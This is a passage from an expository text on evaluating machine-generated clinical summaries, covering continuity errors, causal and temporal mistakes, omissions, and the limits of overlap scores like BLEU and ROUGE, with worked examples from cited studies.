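Connections can also go wrong when every statement is true. In *The Importance of Narrative and Other Lessons from an Evaluation*, Reiter, Gatt and colleagues looked for weaknesses in BT-45's texts after medical staff had used them in an experiment on treatment decisions. They printed one of the poorer texts, which described about 40 minutes of a baby's care. Near the end, the oxygen level measured through the baby's skin "suddenly decreased to 8.1". Two sentences later it "suddenly decreased to 9.3". Readers complained that this made no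 sense, because 9.3 is higher than 8.1.

Both statements matched the signal, so checking each one against the data would find nothing wrong. Between the two falls, however, the reading had risen sharply to about 19. BT-45 correctly treated that value as a sensor fault and left it out as unimportant, but ranked both falls as important enough to mention. It left out intermediate changes in many other cases. Reiter and colleagues call this a problem of continuity, after the film-maker's task of making separately shot scenes fit together.

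A smoother rewrite might well have hidden the fault. Asked to make the two oxygen readings read well, an LLM could write, "Oxygen dipped to 8.1 before recovering to 9.3," which turns a fall into a recovery. BT-45's clumsy wording at least alerted readers that something was missing. This is an inference, since the study did not test any rewrites, but one of its details fits. In the human-written text about the same baby, the toe temperature falls to 35.4 and later "falls" to 35.7, and nobody complained. Perhaps readers missed the contradiction because the prose was better. Reiter and colleagues suggest that distance may matter instead, because the human writer had put a whole paragraph between the two numbers.

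BT-45 also had trouble with the times of longer events. Staff tried to put a line into the baby's vein at 13:53, 13:58 and 14:08, and failed each time. The program grouped the attempts into one event, gave it the time of the first attempt, and reported three failed attempts at 13:53, which is acceptable. But if the last attempt had worked, the same method would have produced "After three attempts, at 13.53 a peripheral venous line was inserted successfully". A reader would think the line went in 15 minutes earlier than it did.

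### What the nurses' texts had and the programs' texts lacked

Two discourse analysts compared some of BT-45's texts with human-written ones. They found that the human texts were much better narratives, which helped the reader make sense of events instead of just listing them. The human writers linked related events, while BT-45 tended to describe each signal separately. For example, BT-45 gave a baby's core temperature as 36.4 and its toe temperature as 34.0, then reported in a new paragraph that the toe temperature had fallen to 33.4. The human writer covered both temperatures in one sentence: "He is warm centrally but T2 [toe temperature] drifts down over the 45 minutes". Across 24 scenarios, 18 of BT-45's paragraphs mentioned only one of the two temperatures, compared with three of the human writers' paragraphs.

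The human sentence contains a judgement ("warm") and a contrast ("but"), although the researchers had asked the writers to leave out explicit medical interpretation. Elsewhere, the human text contained less interpretation than the program's. When a baby's oxygen saturation dropped and staff gave more oxygen, the human text joined the two events with "and", while BT-45's text used "As a result". The program could therefore state causes, but only for the kinds of event its builders had provided for.

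BT-Nurse had similar limits. In *What is in a text and what does it do*, Sambaraju, Reiter and colleagues (2011) compared its passages on clinical history and breathing with those in 32 example summaries that an expert neonatal nurse had written from the records of ten babies. They counted descriptive items, such as clock times, trends and judgements of whether a value was normal, and inferential items, which lead the reader to connect facts. For example, the inferential item "While on BiPAP, oxygen requirement increased to 50% by 23:00" presents BiPAP, a form of breathing support, as the setting for the increase.

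BT-Nurse's texts had more descriptive items than the expert nurse's and fewer inferential ones. The program's texts never described a period with both a start and an end, so they could not present one event as happening during another. Handover notes by nurses on duty were closer to the expert nurse's texts than to the program's, so the difference was probably not just one nurse's style. A second person who coded a sample of the expert nurse's texts mostly agreed with the first coder (a kappa of 0.74, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

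The same paper closely compares two texts about the same shift, one written by a nurse and one by BT-Nurse. The nurse began with the baby breathing ordinary air and ended with him taking breaths of his own. In between, the nurse recorded the insertion of a breathing tube and listed the drugs used for it in brackets. BT-Nurse began with a fall in oxygen saturation and mentioned an event at 14:30 before one at 12:15. It reported the breathing tube, the morphine and the muscle relaxant as separate events that happened at about the same time. A reader unfamiliar with the procedure would not have learned that the drugs were given for it.

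One pair of texts is too few to tell how common these faults were, and BT-Nurse's developers changed some of its causal wording after seeing the analysis. But nurses made related complaints about the final version during the ward trial. One wrote that the statements were accurate but did not present a "picture" of the baby's condition. Another wrote that the summary did not convey "the feeling that the baby has made progress". Sambaraju and colleagues point out that nurses' comments were specific about wrong content and single words, such as "since" with a date, but vague about the story as a whole. They argue that finding such problems takes someone trained to analyse texts.

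The nurse's texts also make accuracy harder to define. The nurse worked only from the electronic record and had not watched the babies, yet described one blood test, taken after a breathing tube was removed, as "reasonably good". If the record held only the test values, that judgement was the nurse's own. The nurse's text could then score lower in a strict check against the record because of features that made it more useful as a narrative.

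### Causes and times in LLM text

LLMs readily add causal links because doctors constantly connect findings with causes in the text the models learn from. Some of these links lack support, such as the causes an LLM chose for some of the sleep-tracker texts and the septic shock Llama gave as the reason for a breathing tube.

It is hard to say how often this happens. Asgari and colleagues class an error as causal when the model's output suggests a cause for a condition without explicit support in the transcript. They found 20 such sentences among 12,999, or about 0.15%. But most sentences in a clinical note do not state a cause, and nobody counted those that do, so the share of causal claims that were unsupported could be many times higher.

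One prompt told GPT-4 not to link conditions to causes unless the doctor had done so. A later prompt without this ban reduced major hallucinations in 25 notes from four to one, but it also changed the layout and style rules, so the comparison does not show whether the ban helped.

The evidence on time is better. In *CliniCIRCA*, Zhang, Ishfaq and colleagues (2026) had LLMs turn 52 discharge summaries into timelines. All the patients had a psychiatric diagnosis, though many were in hospital for another illness. A model first listed the events in a summary, then gave each one a date, which it had to label as exact or approximate. A date counted as exact only if it was written in the description of the event itself. If the model could tell only that an event came before the admission, or couldn't place it at all, it had to label the event that way instead.

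Eleven models did the task, and another LLM, Gemini 3.1 Pro, graded them from 1 to 5 for completeness, for keeping the meaning of each event, and for timing. Each model scored lowest on timing.

| Model | Completeness | Meaning | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.00 | 5.00 | 4.83 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.98 | 5.00 | 4.77 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.77 | 4.90 | 3.44 |
| MedGemma 27B | 4.98 | 4.98 | 2.67 |

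MedGemma, a model trained for medicine, found nearly all the events and described them correctly, but often placed them at the wrong time. An evaluator who checked only whether each event had happened would have rated MedGemma about as highly as the best model.

Gemini 2.5 Pro, which ranked first, belongs to the same model family as its grader, so its narrow lead over Claude means little. Human reviewers, including two psychiatric clinicians, also checked its timelines and found 629 errors among 15,891 events. That is only 4% of events, but about 12 errors per discharge summary. The grader's judgments matched the reviewers' almost perfectly for correct events but much less closely for wrong ones.

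*Zero-Shot Large Language Models for Long Clinical Text Summarization with Temporal Reasoning* (Kruse, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested five open models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, on the records of older patients in intensive care, which are less edited than discharge summaries. The researchers turned each table entry into a short sentence, such as "Glucose is 214 mg/dL", sorted the entries and notes by time, and replaced the dates with phrases like "12 minutes later". Models that could accept longer inputs took in more of the record but still struggled to follow how a patient's condition developed. Searching the record for relevant passages did not fully solve this, and Kruse and colleagues note that cutting a record into passages can break the connection between an event and what followed.

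Duration is another difficulty. The word "sustained" tells a clinician that a high level lasted, which can call for a different response from a single high reading. Shukla, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Summaries of Multimodal Clinical Time Series for Remote Monitoring*, used home-monitoring data from people with dementia and defined a sustained abnormality as one that lasted at least 30 minutes. Four small models that received the raw readings as text reported none of these. With calculated statistics in the prompt, they reported between 0% and 60%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which received graphs, reported all of them. These results are all multiples of 20%, which suggests that the test contained very few sustained abnormalities, perhaps only five. Gemini is also a far stronger model than the others, so its better result may not be due to the graphs.

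### Uncertain records and definite sentences

Wording also shows how sure the writer is. "Your cycle is irregular" and "your cycle may be irregular" report the same observation, but only the first presents it as settled. In a study of menstrual health records, Ayadi and colleagues measured how often LLMs turned uncertain observations into definite statements.

A record counted as uncertain if it had missing fields or a confidence score below 0.60. The score for a summary of such a record was the share of its claims that were definite, meaning they had no hedging word such as "may", "might" or "likely". Only claims that contained words such as "phase", "ovulation", "trend" or "normal" counted towards the score.

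| Average over three models | Plain prompt | Constrained | Constrained with retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of uncertain claims stated as definite | 0.297 | 0.263 | 0.248 |
| Uncertain claims per summary | 1.17 | 1.76 | 2.70 |

The share of overconfident claims fell for all three models as the researchers added instructions and then retrieval. Ayadi and colleagues see this as the clearest benefit of their method. But the number of uncertain claims per summary more than doubled, so a reader may still have met more overconfident claims. If the average shares applied evenly to all claims, a summary would contain about 0.35 overconfident claims with the plain prompt and 0.67 with constraints and retrieval.

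The median score was 0 for every model and prompt, so at least half of the summaries had no such claims. The averages come from a minority that had many. Some summaries may have scored 0 only because they left out the uncertain parts of the record.

Counting hedging words is a crude test of certainty. The method treats a whole record as uncertain if one field is missing, so it can flag a definite statement about resting heart rate even if the device measured heart rate well and only the temperature is missing. It also passes any sentence that contains "may", even if the word doesn't apply to the doubtful part. No person checked the results. The scores can show that a prompt made a model hedge more, but not that it hedged in the right places. Testing that would require comparing the strength of each statement with the strength of its evidence.

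### Whether clinical inference is an error

Doctors accept some inferences in clinical notes, and some researchers want evaluators to do the same. *Beyond Literal Summarization*, by the research team at the company Augnito, argues that writing a clinical note is an act of interpretation. In the paper's sample consultation, a patient has burning stomach pain after meals and has taken ibuprofen almost daily for six months. The doctor stops the ibuprofen and orders a test for bacteria that cause ulcers, but does not name a diagnosis. The LLM's note lists peptic ulcer disease. Under a strict rule this is a hallucination, but a colleague reading the note would expect a working diagnosis.

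The paper sorts claims into levels. It accepts direct statements, rewordings and reasonable inferences, and rejects unfounded speculation and claims that contradict what someone said. The team had an LLM judge notes from 100 consultations twice. The LLM was first told to reject anything not explicitly stated, then told to accept reasonable inference and given access to medical reference data. The average hallucination rate it found fell from 35.2% to 9.1%. Human annotators found a rate of 10.4%.

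Much of that drop came from the strict judge rejecting equivalent terms rather than inferences. It rejected "emesis" because the patient had said "vomiting", and "lisinopril" because the patient had used the brand name Zestril. These rejections are mistakes under almost any rule, but the paper's totals combine them with disputed diagnoses. The second judge and the human annotators had similar averages, but they may not have objected to the same claims.

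The better argument for allowing inference is that it can help patients. The patient in the sample is allergic to penicillin, and the usual treatment for the bacteria includes a type of penicillin. The LLM's note specifies treatment without penicillin, though the doctor had not mentioned avoiding it. If developers train models to avoid everything that a strict judge rejects, the models may stop making useful additions like this one.

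Those who prefer a strict rule worry about plausible errors. *AgenticSum* forbids its LLM grader to use clinical knowledge or plausible inference, to reduce confirmation bias. A grader that knows medicine may accept a claim because it is expected, and a fluent model mostly produces expected claims. Asgari and colleagues, who worked for Tortus AI, which develops note-writing software, also require evidence in the transcript. The plan in the sample note from *Beyond Literal Summarization* includes considering a specialist referral if symptoms persist. The doctor never said this, but the paper accepts the addition as standard care. Asgari and colleagues would count it as a hallucination, and they found major hallucinations most often in the plan.

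The sample note also shows how easily an inference can go too far. The patient said he had smoked for about fifteen years, and the note records a "15 pack-year history". Pack-years are years of smoking multiplied by packs a day, so the number assumes a pack a day, although it looks like a translation into medical language. Nobody had asked how much he smoked. The paper gives "Likely PUD" (peptic ulcer disease) as an example of an acceptable inference, but the note lists the disease without "likely", even though the doctor had told the patient that they needed to do some tests.

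How much inference is acceptable depends partly on who reads the text. A doctor who has just seen the patient can delete a wrong diagnosis from a draft, but a general practitioner who receives a discharge summary was not there and cannot tell which statements the hospital doctors made and which the model inferred. Zhang and colleagues were cautious when they analysed three of their timelines. If a record mentioned a risk factor and a disorder without linking them, they described the two as documented together, not as cause and effect.

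For the invented patient, a model could write, "Spironolactone may have contributed to the high potassium." A doctor would find this reasonable, and the wording marks it as an inference. A strict judge would still reject it, because the table gives no cause. A permissive judge might accept it, but might also accept "Spironolactone caused the high potassium". Neither judge would reward the model for choosing the more careful sentence.

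## Omission: what the summary leaves out

Every check described so far starts from a statement in the summary. A summary that omits the invented patient's last potassium value can therefore pass them all, but a general practitioner who doesn't know the value may see no reason to repeat the test.

Whether a missing detail counts as an omission depends on the reader's task. A general practitioner taking over treatment needs to know that the patient's potassium was 3.2, but a dermatologist seeing the patient a year later probably doesn't.

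Summaries have to leave out most of the record to save time, and doctors cut heavily when they write their own. In *OmitEHR*, Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026) collected the notes from 5,000 hospital stays, about 580 sentences per stay. They had an LLM compare each sentence with the account of the stay in the doctors' own discharge summary. The accounts directly stated the content of only 5.9% of the sentences and touched on another 30.5%. The remaining 63.5% had no counterpart. An evaluator therefore has to decide what the reader needed before counting what is missing.

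### Recall and weighted recall

Once there is a list of needed items, recall is the share that the summary conveys:

recall = needed items conveyed ÷ all needed items

Weighted recall gives each item a weight according to its importance:

weighted recall = weight of the needed items conveyed ÷ weight of all needed items

A list for the invented patient's general practitioner could have five items. The last column refers to this LLM summary: "Potassium was high on admission because of spironolactone and settled with treatment, and kidney function returned to normal."

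| Item the reader needs | Weight | Conveyed? |
|---|---|---|
| The first potassium was high | 1 | Yes |
| The last potassium was low | 3 | No, "settled" suggests the opposite |
| Creatinine is still raised | 2 | No, "returned to normal" contradicts it |
| Doctors stopped spironolactone | 2 | No, the summary only blames the drug |
| Furosemide continues | 2 | No |

Recall is 1/5, or 0.2. Weighted recall is 1/10, or 0.1, because the only item conveyed is the least important one.

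Two of the missing items also counted against the summary's accuracy because the summary contradicts the record on them. They lower recall by the same amount as the two drug items, which the summary only omits. But a false reassurance is worse than an omission because it discourages the reader from checking the record.

The choice of weights can determine which of two summaries scores higher. Suppose one summary conveys only that the last potassium was low and that furosemide continues, and another conveys only that the first potassium was high and that doctors stopped spironolactone. Both have an unweighted recall of 0.4. With the weights in the table, weighted recall is 0.5 for the first and 0.3 for the second. But a pharmacist investigating whether spironolactone had harmed the patient might give the five items weights of 3, 1, 2, 3 and 1. The scores would then be 0.2 and 0.6.

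### Who decides what matters

The builders of BT-45 and their medical advisers decided what its summaries would leave out. Their rules scored each event for medical importance, and the program wrote about the high-scoring events and omitted the rest.

BT-45's rules ranked events by their importance to the baby's health, so its summaries left out sensor artefacts, the false readings that appear when, for example, a probe comes loose from the baby's skin. The system correctly identified these readings as false. But intensive care staff also have to keep the monitors working, and without any mention of the artefacts they were less likely to notice that the equipment needed attention.

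BT-Nurse had a similar problem with a single fact. During the ward trial, nurses made 185 comments about content, 109 of them about something missing. Many of these concerned subjects such as nutrition, which the program did not cover. Hunter and colleagues report that even without those comments, nurses asked for more content much more often than for less. One nurse wrote that a baby was "VERY small" and that the summary should have included the size of the breathing tube, 2.0. BT-Nurse's builders had left tube size out of every summary because it usually isn't important, but for this baby it was. They could have added a rule for very small babies, but someone has to think of each exception and write a rule for it.

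The nurses' comments show why readers should help set the weights. But the comments are an imperfect guide to the right length, because the nurses did not have to choose what the program should cut to make room.

Weights can also come from a simulated task. *Extrinsically-Focused Evaluation of Omissions in Medical Summarization* (2023) presents MED-OMIT, a method for notes written from doctor-patient conversations. An LLM lists the facts in the conversation and identifies those missing from the note. The method then weights each missing fact by how much it changes a simulated differential diagnosis, a list of the conditions the patient might have. The paper reports that these weights agree with medical experts' views. They suit a reader making a diagnosis, but a general practitioner taking over treatment has other needs. Knowing that furosemide continues after discharge would hardly change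 a list of possible diagnoses, but it makes the low potassium more urgent.

Language models give unstable answers when asked directly how much a fact matters. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, had two leading models grade the importance of the same details, and their agreement was barely better than chance (kappa 0.177). Two models given written criteria reached 0.662, although they were a different pair grading a partly different set of facts. Written criteria make the grading more consistent, but whoever writes them in effect sets the weight of each fact. Evaluators should therefore name the intended reader and fix the weights before scoring any summaries.

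### Errors in emergency department summaries

Williams, Bains and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, relied on reviewers' judgement instead of a fixed list to identify omissions. They sampled 100 visits to a San Francisco emergency department by adults who went home afterwards. GPT-4 and the older GPT-3.5-turbo each summarised the emergency clinicians' notes, which had a median length of about 800 words.

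Two trainee emergency doctors compared each summary with the note and settled their disagreements by discussion, or with a senior doctor's help. They recorded an omission when the summary left out something in the note that they considered relevant. An inaccuracy was a statement that was wrong or contradicted the note, and a hallucination was invented information about something the note did not cover.

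| Share of summaries with at least one | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5-turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Inaccuracy | 10% | 36% |
| Hallucination | 42% | 64% |
| Omission | 47% | 50% |
| No error of any kind | 33% | 10% |

GPT-4 made far fewer inaccurate statements than the older model, but left out relevant information in only slightly fewer summaries. It achieved this slightly lower omission rate with much shorter summaries, which had a median of 235 words compared with 370.

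Omissions were most common in the physical examination findings (20% of GPT-4's summaries), followed by the history of the patient's complaint (10%). Hallucinations and inaccuracies were most common in the plan for further care. A doctor who checked only the plan, where a false statement could do the most damage, would miss most of the omissions.

A senior emergency doctor also scored each of GPT-4's errors for potential harm, from 0 for none to 7 for death. Omissions averaged 0.67, close to inaccuracies at 0.70 and above hallucinations at 0.42. Only three errors scored 4 or more. One was a hallucination, scored 6, in which GPT-4 incorrectly filled in words that the hospital had removed for privacy and reported a probable stroke in a patient with migraine. The other two were omissions scored 4, indicating potential permanent harm. One summary left out that staff had activated the emergency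 procedure for a suspected stroke, and the other left out the patient's measured eye pressure.

The omissions behind the low averages vary widely. The reviewers' list includes a previous blood clot in the lung, a possible paracetamol overdose and a report of a suspicious injury, but also a drug test that a reviewer described as "not extremely relevant". A plain count weights them all equally. The harm scores can serve as weights, but they are only a rough guide because they came from one doctor and Williams and colleagues added them after the main analysis.

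Williams and colleagues found that reviewers agreed on omissions 91.9% of the time before discussion, compared with 93.6% for hallucinations and 95.8% for inaccuracies. They attribute the lower agreement on omissions to doctors' preferences about what a summary should include. Their study understates the difficulty of summarising a whole record, because the models had to summarise only one note.

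Other studies also found more omissions than hallucinations. Lin and colleagues report that in Kahl and colleagues' test of Epic's summariser, doctors flagged 46 omissions and five hallucinations across 147 summaries. Fox and colleagues cite three audits of software that writes notes from consultations, in which omissions made up 54% to 86% of all errors.

### Almost perfectly faithful, with half the concepts missing

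Zhang and colleagues turned discharge summaries into timelines, then had Gemini 2.5 Pro write a shorter prose account from each of the 52 corrected timelines. Two clinicians specified the content in advance. The accounts had to cover the reason for admission, procedures, treatment changes, discharge arrangements and any social history relevant to mental health. They had to exclude laboratory values, vital signs, examination findings, allergies and most past illnesses.

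An LLM judge found 99.93% of the claims in these accounts faithful. The researchers also used software that recognises medical concepts, such as diseases and drugs, to compare the accounts with the original discharge summaries. The originals contained 72.5% of the concepts in the accounts (precision), but the accounts contained only about half of the concepts in the originals (recall of 0.519). The faithfulness judge could not have detected this gap, because it scored only the claims in the accounts. Its instructions were also inconsistent. They required every event related to mental health or social history to be present, but ruled out penalties for omissions.

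The accounts had a recall of 0.519, but they probably lost closer to a third of the concepts than a half, because the software overlooks some matches. By the same measure, the full timelines had a recall of only 0.812, although human reviewers found just one event missing from all 52. The clinicians had also excluded a great deal on purpose, so recall does not measure how much readers missed of what they needed.

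The specification can itself cause an important omission. It excluded examination findings, and with them descriptions of patients' mood, which Zhang and colleagues acknowledge are central to following psychiatric symptoms. For the invented patient, it would exclude every potassium and creatinine value. A model could follow the specification exactly and score close to 100% for faithfulness without mentioning that the patient is going home with low potassium.

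### Why the text gives no sign

"Potassium was high on admission, and doctors stopped spironolactone" is a reasonable summary for a patient whose potassium was 4.4 at discharge, but a dangerous one for a patient whose potassium was 3.2. A reader cannot tell from the sentence which patient it describes. A false claim at least gives the reader something to look up, but to notice an omission, the reader must already know or suspect the missing fact, or go through the record, which is the work the summary was supposed to save.

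The nurse could ask for the tube size because she knew about the baby from outside the text, but a general practitioner who receives a discharge summary often has no such knowledge.

A fixed layout can make some gaps visible. If a form has a line for "potassium at discharge" and the line is empty, the reader knows something is missing, whereas a prose paragraph can omit the value without any visible gap. BT-Nurse's section on the baby's current status had fixed slots like this. But a form can show gaps only for facts its designers expected to matter, and in BT-Nurse tube size was not one of them.

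### Checking from the record to the summary

A check for omissions has to start from the record and look for each important item in the summary. Ayadi and colleagues did this for their menstrual health summaries with reverse entailment. They chose a fixed set of important fields, including cycle phase, sleep, resting heart rate and symptoms, and turned each field that had a value into a short statement. The entailment network then tested whether the summary entailed each statement. If it did not, the field counted as omitted:

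omission rate = important fields not entailed by the summary ÷ important fields with a value

This is 1 minus recall with equal weights, so the rate for the invented summary would be 0.8.

| Omission rate | Plain prompt | Constrained | Constrained with retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.219 | 0.195 | 0.130 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.176 | 0.147 | 0.167 |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.264 | 0.273 | 0.286 |

GPT-4o left out less as the researchers added instructions and definitions, while Phi-4-mini appeared to leave out more. Ayadi and colleagues suspect this is partly because Phi-4-mini tended to explain the data instead of repeating values such as "Resting HR: 71.3". The network could count a field as omitted even when the summary conveyed it in other words. As with the accuracy scores, nobody checked the network's results, so it is unclear how much of each rate is real omission.

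The choice of fields also limits the result. As an example of omission, the paper describes a summary that drops the confidence score or the uncertainty about cycle phase. But the list of fields includes the phase and not the confidence score, so a summary could make a doubtful record look reliable and still get a perfect score.

Clinical notes have no fixed fields to check, and many evaluators simply ask an LLM whether anything is missing. Fox and colleagues tested how well this works on notes written from consultations. They made 500 pairs of notes that differed by one error, which was a removed fact in 298 pairs and an added or altered fact in the other 202. An LLM judge scored each note against the consultation transcript, and the researchers measured how often the flawed note scored lower. Guessing would give 0.5. Across eight judge designs, the rate was 0.79 to 0.94 for added or altered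 facts but only 0.50 to 0.63 for omissions.

Fox and colleagues suggest that this gap arises because an LLM judge can check an added or altered fact against the transcript, but a missing fact leaves no passage in the note to check. Rewording the question or taking a vote among several answers did not help much. They also cite an experiment in which reviewing doctors caught planted omissions about as often as other errors, so the weakness seems specific to LLM judges.

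Detection improved when the model first listed the facts in the transcript and then checked whether each one was in the note. A version that used a single request flagged 36.9% of the notes with an omission and 6.2% of the complete notes. A version that used separate steps flagged 24.6% and 2.7%, respectively, and named the missing fact. Both performed poorly when the note also mentioned the removed fact elsewhere.

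These detection rates are too low to treat a passed note as complete. Suppose 47 of 100 notes have an omission, the rate found in GPT-4's emergency department summaries. At the detection rates Fox and colleagues measured, the single request would flag about 17 of them and pass the other 30. It would also pass about 50 complete notes, so more than a third of the passed notes would have an omission.

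A list of every fact in a hospital record would be very long, so a check for omissions also has to identify which facts matter. For OmitEHR, Lin and colleagues trained a small neural network on past discharge summaries to estimate the probability that a doctor would have included the content of each sentence in a patient's notes. OmitEHR keeps the 100 highest-scoring sentences, and an LLM checks whether the new summary covers them. Any it does not cover become candidate omissions. The LLM checks only 100 sentences however long the record is, so the cost stays between 3 and 13 cents per summary.

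Lin and colleagues tested OmitEHR on Gemini 2.5 Pro's summaries of 25 hospital stays. Two clinicians reviewed the ten highest-ranked candidate omissions for each stay, without knowing which method had produced them. At least one clinician confirmed an average of 5.6 of OmitEHR's candidates, compared with 3.3 from a method in which an LLM judged the importance of every sentence. The count would be lower if both clinicians had to agree. Each candidate also came with an LLM's explanation of its context, which may have made it look more important. The trial shows that many of the candidates were useful, but it did not measure how many omissions OmitEHR missed, because the clinicians reviewed only the highest-ranked ones.

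OmitEHR takes its weights from what doctors have done, so it doesn't need a model or a committee to decide what matters. But the probability that doctors mention a fact is not the same as its importance to the next reader. If hospital doctors regularly forget to tell general practitioners about something, the network will learn that it can be left out. The network scores each sentence in the context of the rest of the record, so it could in principle learn that tube size matters for a very small baby, if doctors had written it down in enough similar cases.

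## Comparison with human-written summaries, and automatic graders

A doctor who writes a summary has already decided what matters, so the summary seems like a ready-made standard for judging a generated one. Evaluators who use it as a reference summary don't have to list the important facts themselves, and a program can compare the two.

Most such programs count n-grams, which are runs of n words. BLEU, a score from machine translation, is a form of precision. It measures the share of the generated text's n-grams that also occur in the reference. The usual version, BLEU-4, takes the geometric mean of the shares for runs of one, two, three and four words, and lowers the score of texts shorter than the reference. The ROUGE scores from document summarisation, including ROUGE-L, are closer to recall, because they measure how much of the reference the generated text contains.

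Suppose the reference for the invented patient is "Potassium fell from 5.6 to 3.2 mmol/L over four days and is now below the normal range."

| Generated sentence | True? | ROUGE-L | BLEU-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Potassium fell from 5.6 to 2.3 mmol/L over four days and is now below the normal range." | No | 0.94 | 0.83 |
| "Potassium dropped from 5.6 to 3.2 mmol/L over four days and is now below the normal range." | Yes | 0.94 | 0.88 |
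| "Over four days, potassium went from 5.6 down to 3.2 mmol/L, which is too low." | Yes | 0.41 | 0 |

A potassium of 2.3 would be an emergency, but the wrong number leaves the first sentence with only one fewer matching word out of 17. The harmless change from "fell" to "dropped" has the same effect. The last sentence is true but scores 0 on BLEU-4 because it shares no four-word sequence with the reference. A wrong number affects the score even less in a longer text, and with a 235-word reference it would lower ROUGE-L by about 0.004.

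BLEU works best on a large set of texts with several references for each, so a score for one sentence means little. Averaging over many texts evens out chance differences in wording, but it does not make BLEU penalize a wrong number more heavily.

### Weather forecasts and the early case against overlap scores

Reiter and Belz (2009), in *An Investigation into the Validity of Some Metrics*, tested whether such scores agree with readers' ratings. They used SumTime, an Aberdeen program that wrote wind forecasts for offshore oil rigs from numerical data. They compared its forecasts with those of a simple template program, four other generators and human forecasters. In their second experiment, 14 experienced forecast readers looked at the data and rated texts on seven-point scales for clarity and accuracy. Three meteorologists wrote reference forecasts from the same data.

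The table gives the correlation between each score and the readers' average ratings, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. NIST is a variant of BLEU that gives rarer n-grams more weight.

| Score | Correlation with clarity | Correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| NIST | 0.70 | −0.12 |
| BLEU-4 | 0.58 | −0.28 |
| ROUGE-2 | 0.40 | −0.38 |

Only the 0.70 was statistically significant, and only by a lenient test. Seven kinds of text are too few to conclude from the negative figures that the scores penalise accuracy, but there is no evidence here that they measure it. Readers rated SumTime highest for both clarity and accuracy, while BLEU ranked it fifth of the seven. Readers placed the template program second for accuracy, but it came last on every automatic score.

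Reiter and Belz explain that readers judge how well a text serves them, while overlap scores measure how closely it matches what writers produce, which is not always what serves readers best. Readers in this experiment rated SumTime's forecasts as significantly more accurate than the human forecasters' texts.

References also take a long time to produce if nobody writes them as part of normal work. For the BabyTalk project, Reiter and Belz estimated that an experienced clinician could need several hours to write one text from the raw data, and two to three months for 100.

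To see how far the problem extended beyond weather forecasts, Reiter (2018), in *A Structured Review of the Validity of BLEU*, collected 284 correlations between BLEU and human judgement from 34 papers. He compared BLEU to a surrogate endpoint in medicine, a measurement used in place of the outcome that matters. For example, researchers may test an AIDS drug by measuring the amount of virus in patients' blood instead of waiting to see how long the patients live. A German institute that assesses medical treatments generally accepts a surrogate only if its correlation with the real outcome is at least about 0.7.

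BLEU mostly met that standard for comparisons between whole machine translation systems, but not for single translations or for NLG. Even for translation systems, its correlation with human rankings varied widely, from 0.12 in 2008 to 0.90 in 2013 for German-to-English news in the same yearly competition. Only one of the 34 papers compared system-level BLEU scores with people's performance at a task, and all the correlations it reported were low or negative. Reiter concluded that BLEU could help developers of translation systems discard bad ideas, but that researchers should not use it to judge individual texts, evaluate other kinds of systems or test scientific hypotheses.

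*Expert evaluation of large language models for clinical dialogue summarization* (2025) likewise found that ROUGE may be unreliable for summaries of clinical conversations, but that scores from UniEval, a neural network trained to score text, correlated well with human ratings.

### Errors and gaps in the references

Even a perfect measure of similarity is limited by the quality of the reference. Fox and colleagues compared 98 clinician-written notes, from two public collections used as references, with the transcripts of their consultations. Every note had at least one material discrepancy, with an average of 10.7 per note in one collection and 7.1 in the other. In the first collection, 56% of all discrepancies were missing facts. Others were plain errors, or uncertain statements recorded as certain. For example, one doctor's "I think you've got a little contusion" became a definite diagnosis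 in the note.

Some of the missing facts were probably left out for good reason, since a concise note can omit much of a conversation. But if the reference omits an important fact, a generated note gets no credit for including it. A note that repeats an error in the reference also scores higher than one that corrects it.

In discharge summaries, the bigger problem is that doctors add information that isn't in the earlier notes. *Discharge Summary Generation Is Not Just Summarization* (Dua, Wolff and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of a doctor's summary a model could have found in those notes. Its method, FairSumEval, compares the notes, the doctor's summary and the generated summary. Two models, the general-purpose Llama-3.3-70B and the medical Med42-v2-70B, summarized the notes from each of 200 hospital stays in MIMIC-III. Another LLM, GPT-OSS 120B, split all the summaries into atomic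 facts, then judged whether the notes fully supported each fact and whether the other summary contained it.

| Source of the summaries | Facts | Facts with support in the notes | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 33,522 | 6,301 | 18.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 10,417 | 6,814 | 65.4% |
| Med42-v2-70B | 11,900 | 7,560 | 63.5% |

A model that found every supported fact in the doctors' summaries would still have reproduced less than a fifth of their content.

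A fact labelled unsupported can still be correct. A doctor discharging the invented patient might write "repeat potassium in one week", a decision made that morning and absent from the earlier notes. Other facts may have come from a conversation with the patient, from the doctor's own synthesis, or from laboratory results and drug orders, which Dua and colleagues did not include in the evidence. The models had no such sources, so their unsupported facts are more likely to be inferences or inventions, though the label doesn't distinguish between the two.

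### Two overlap scores instead of one

FairSumEval gives each generated summary one overlap score for supported facts and another for unsupported facts. Both scores use the same formula:

overlap = m ÷ (r + g − m)

Here r is the number of facts in the reference, g is the number in the generated summary, and m is the number that match. The score is 1 if the two summaries contain the same facts and 0 if they share none. One summary may be split into finer facts than the other, so the number of matches depends on which summary's facts are counted. For this reason, m is the average of the two counts.

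Across all 200 stays, for example, the doctors' summaries had 6,301 supported facts and Llama's had 6,814. Llama's summaries covered 2,091 of the doctors' facts, and the doctors' summaries covered 3,240 of Llama's. The average of these two counts, m, is 2,665.5, which gives an overlap of 0.26. Dua and colleagues calculated the scores for each stay and then averaged them.

| Average overlap with the doctors' summaries | Supported facts | Unsupported facts |
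|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.255 | 0.030 |
| Med42-v2-70B | 0.236 | 0.026 |

Part of this large gap comes from the length of the summaries. The doctors wrote 27,221 unsupported facts and Llama wrote 3,603. Even if every unsupported fact from Llama had matched a different one from the doctors, the overlap for all stays together would have been only 0.13.

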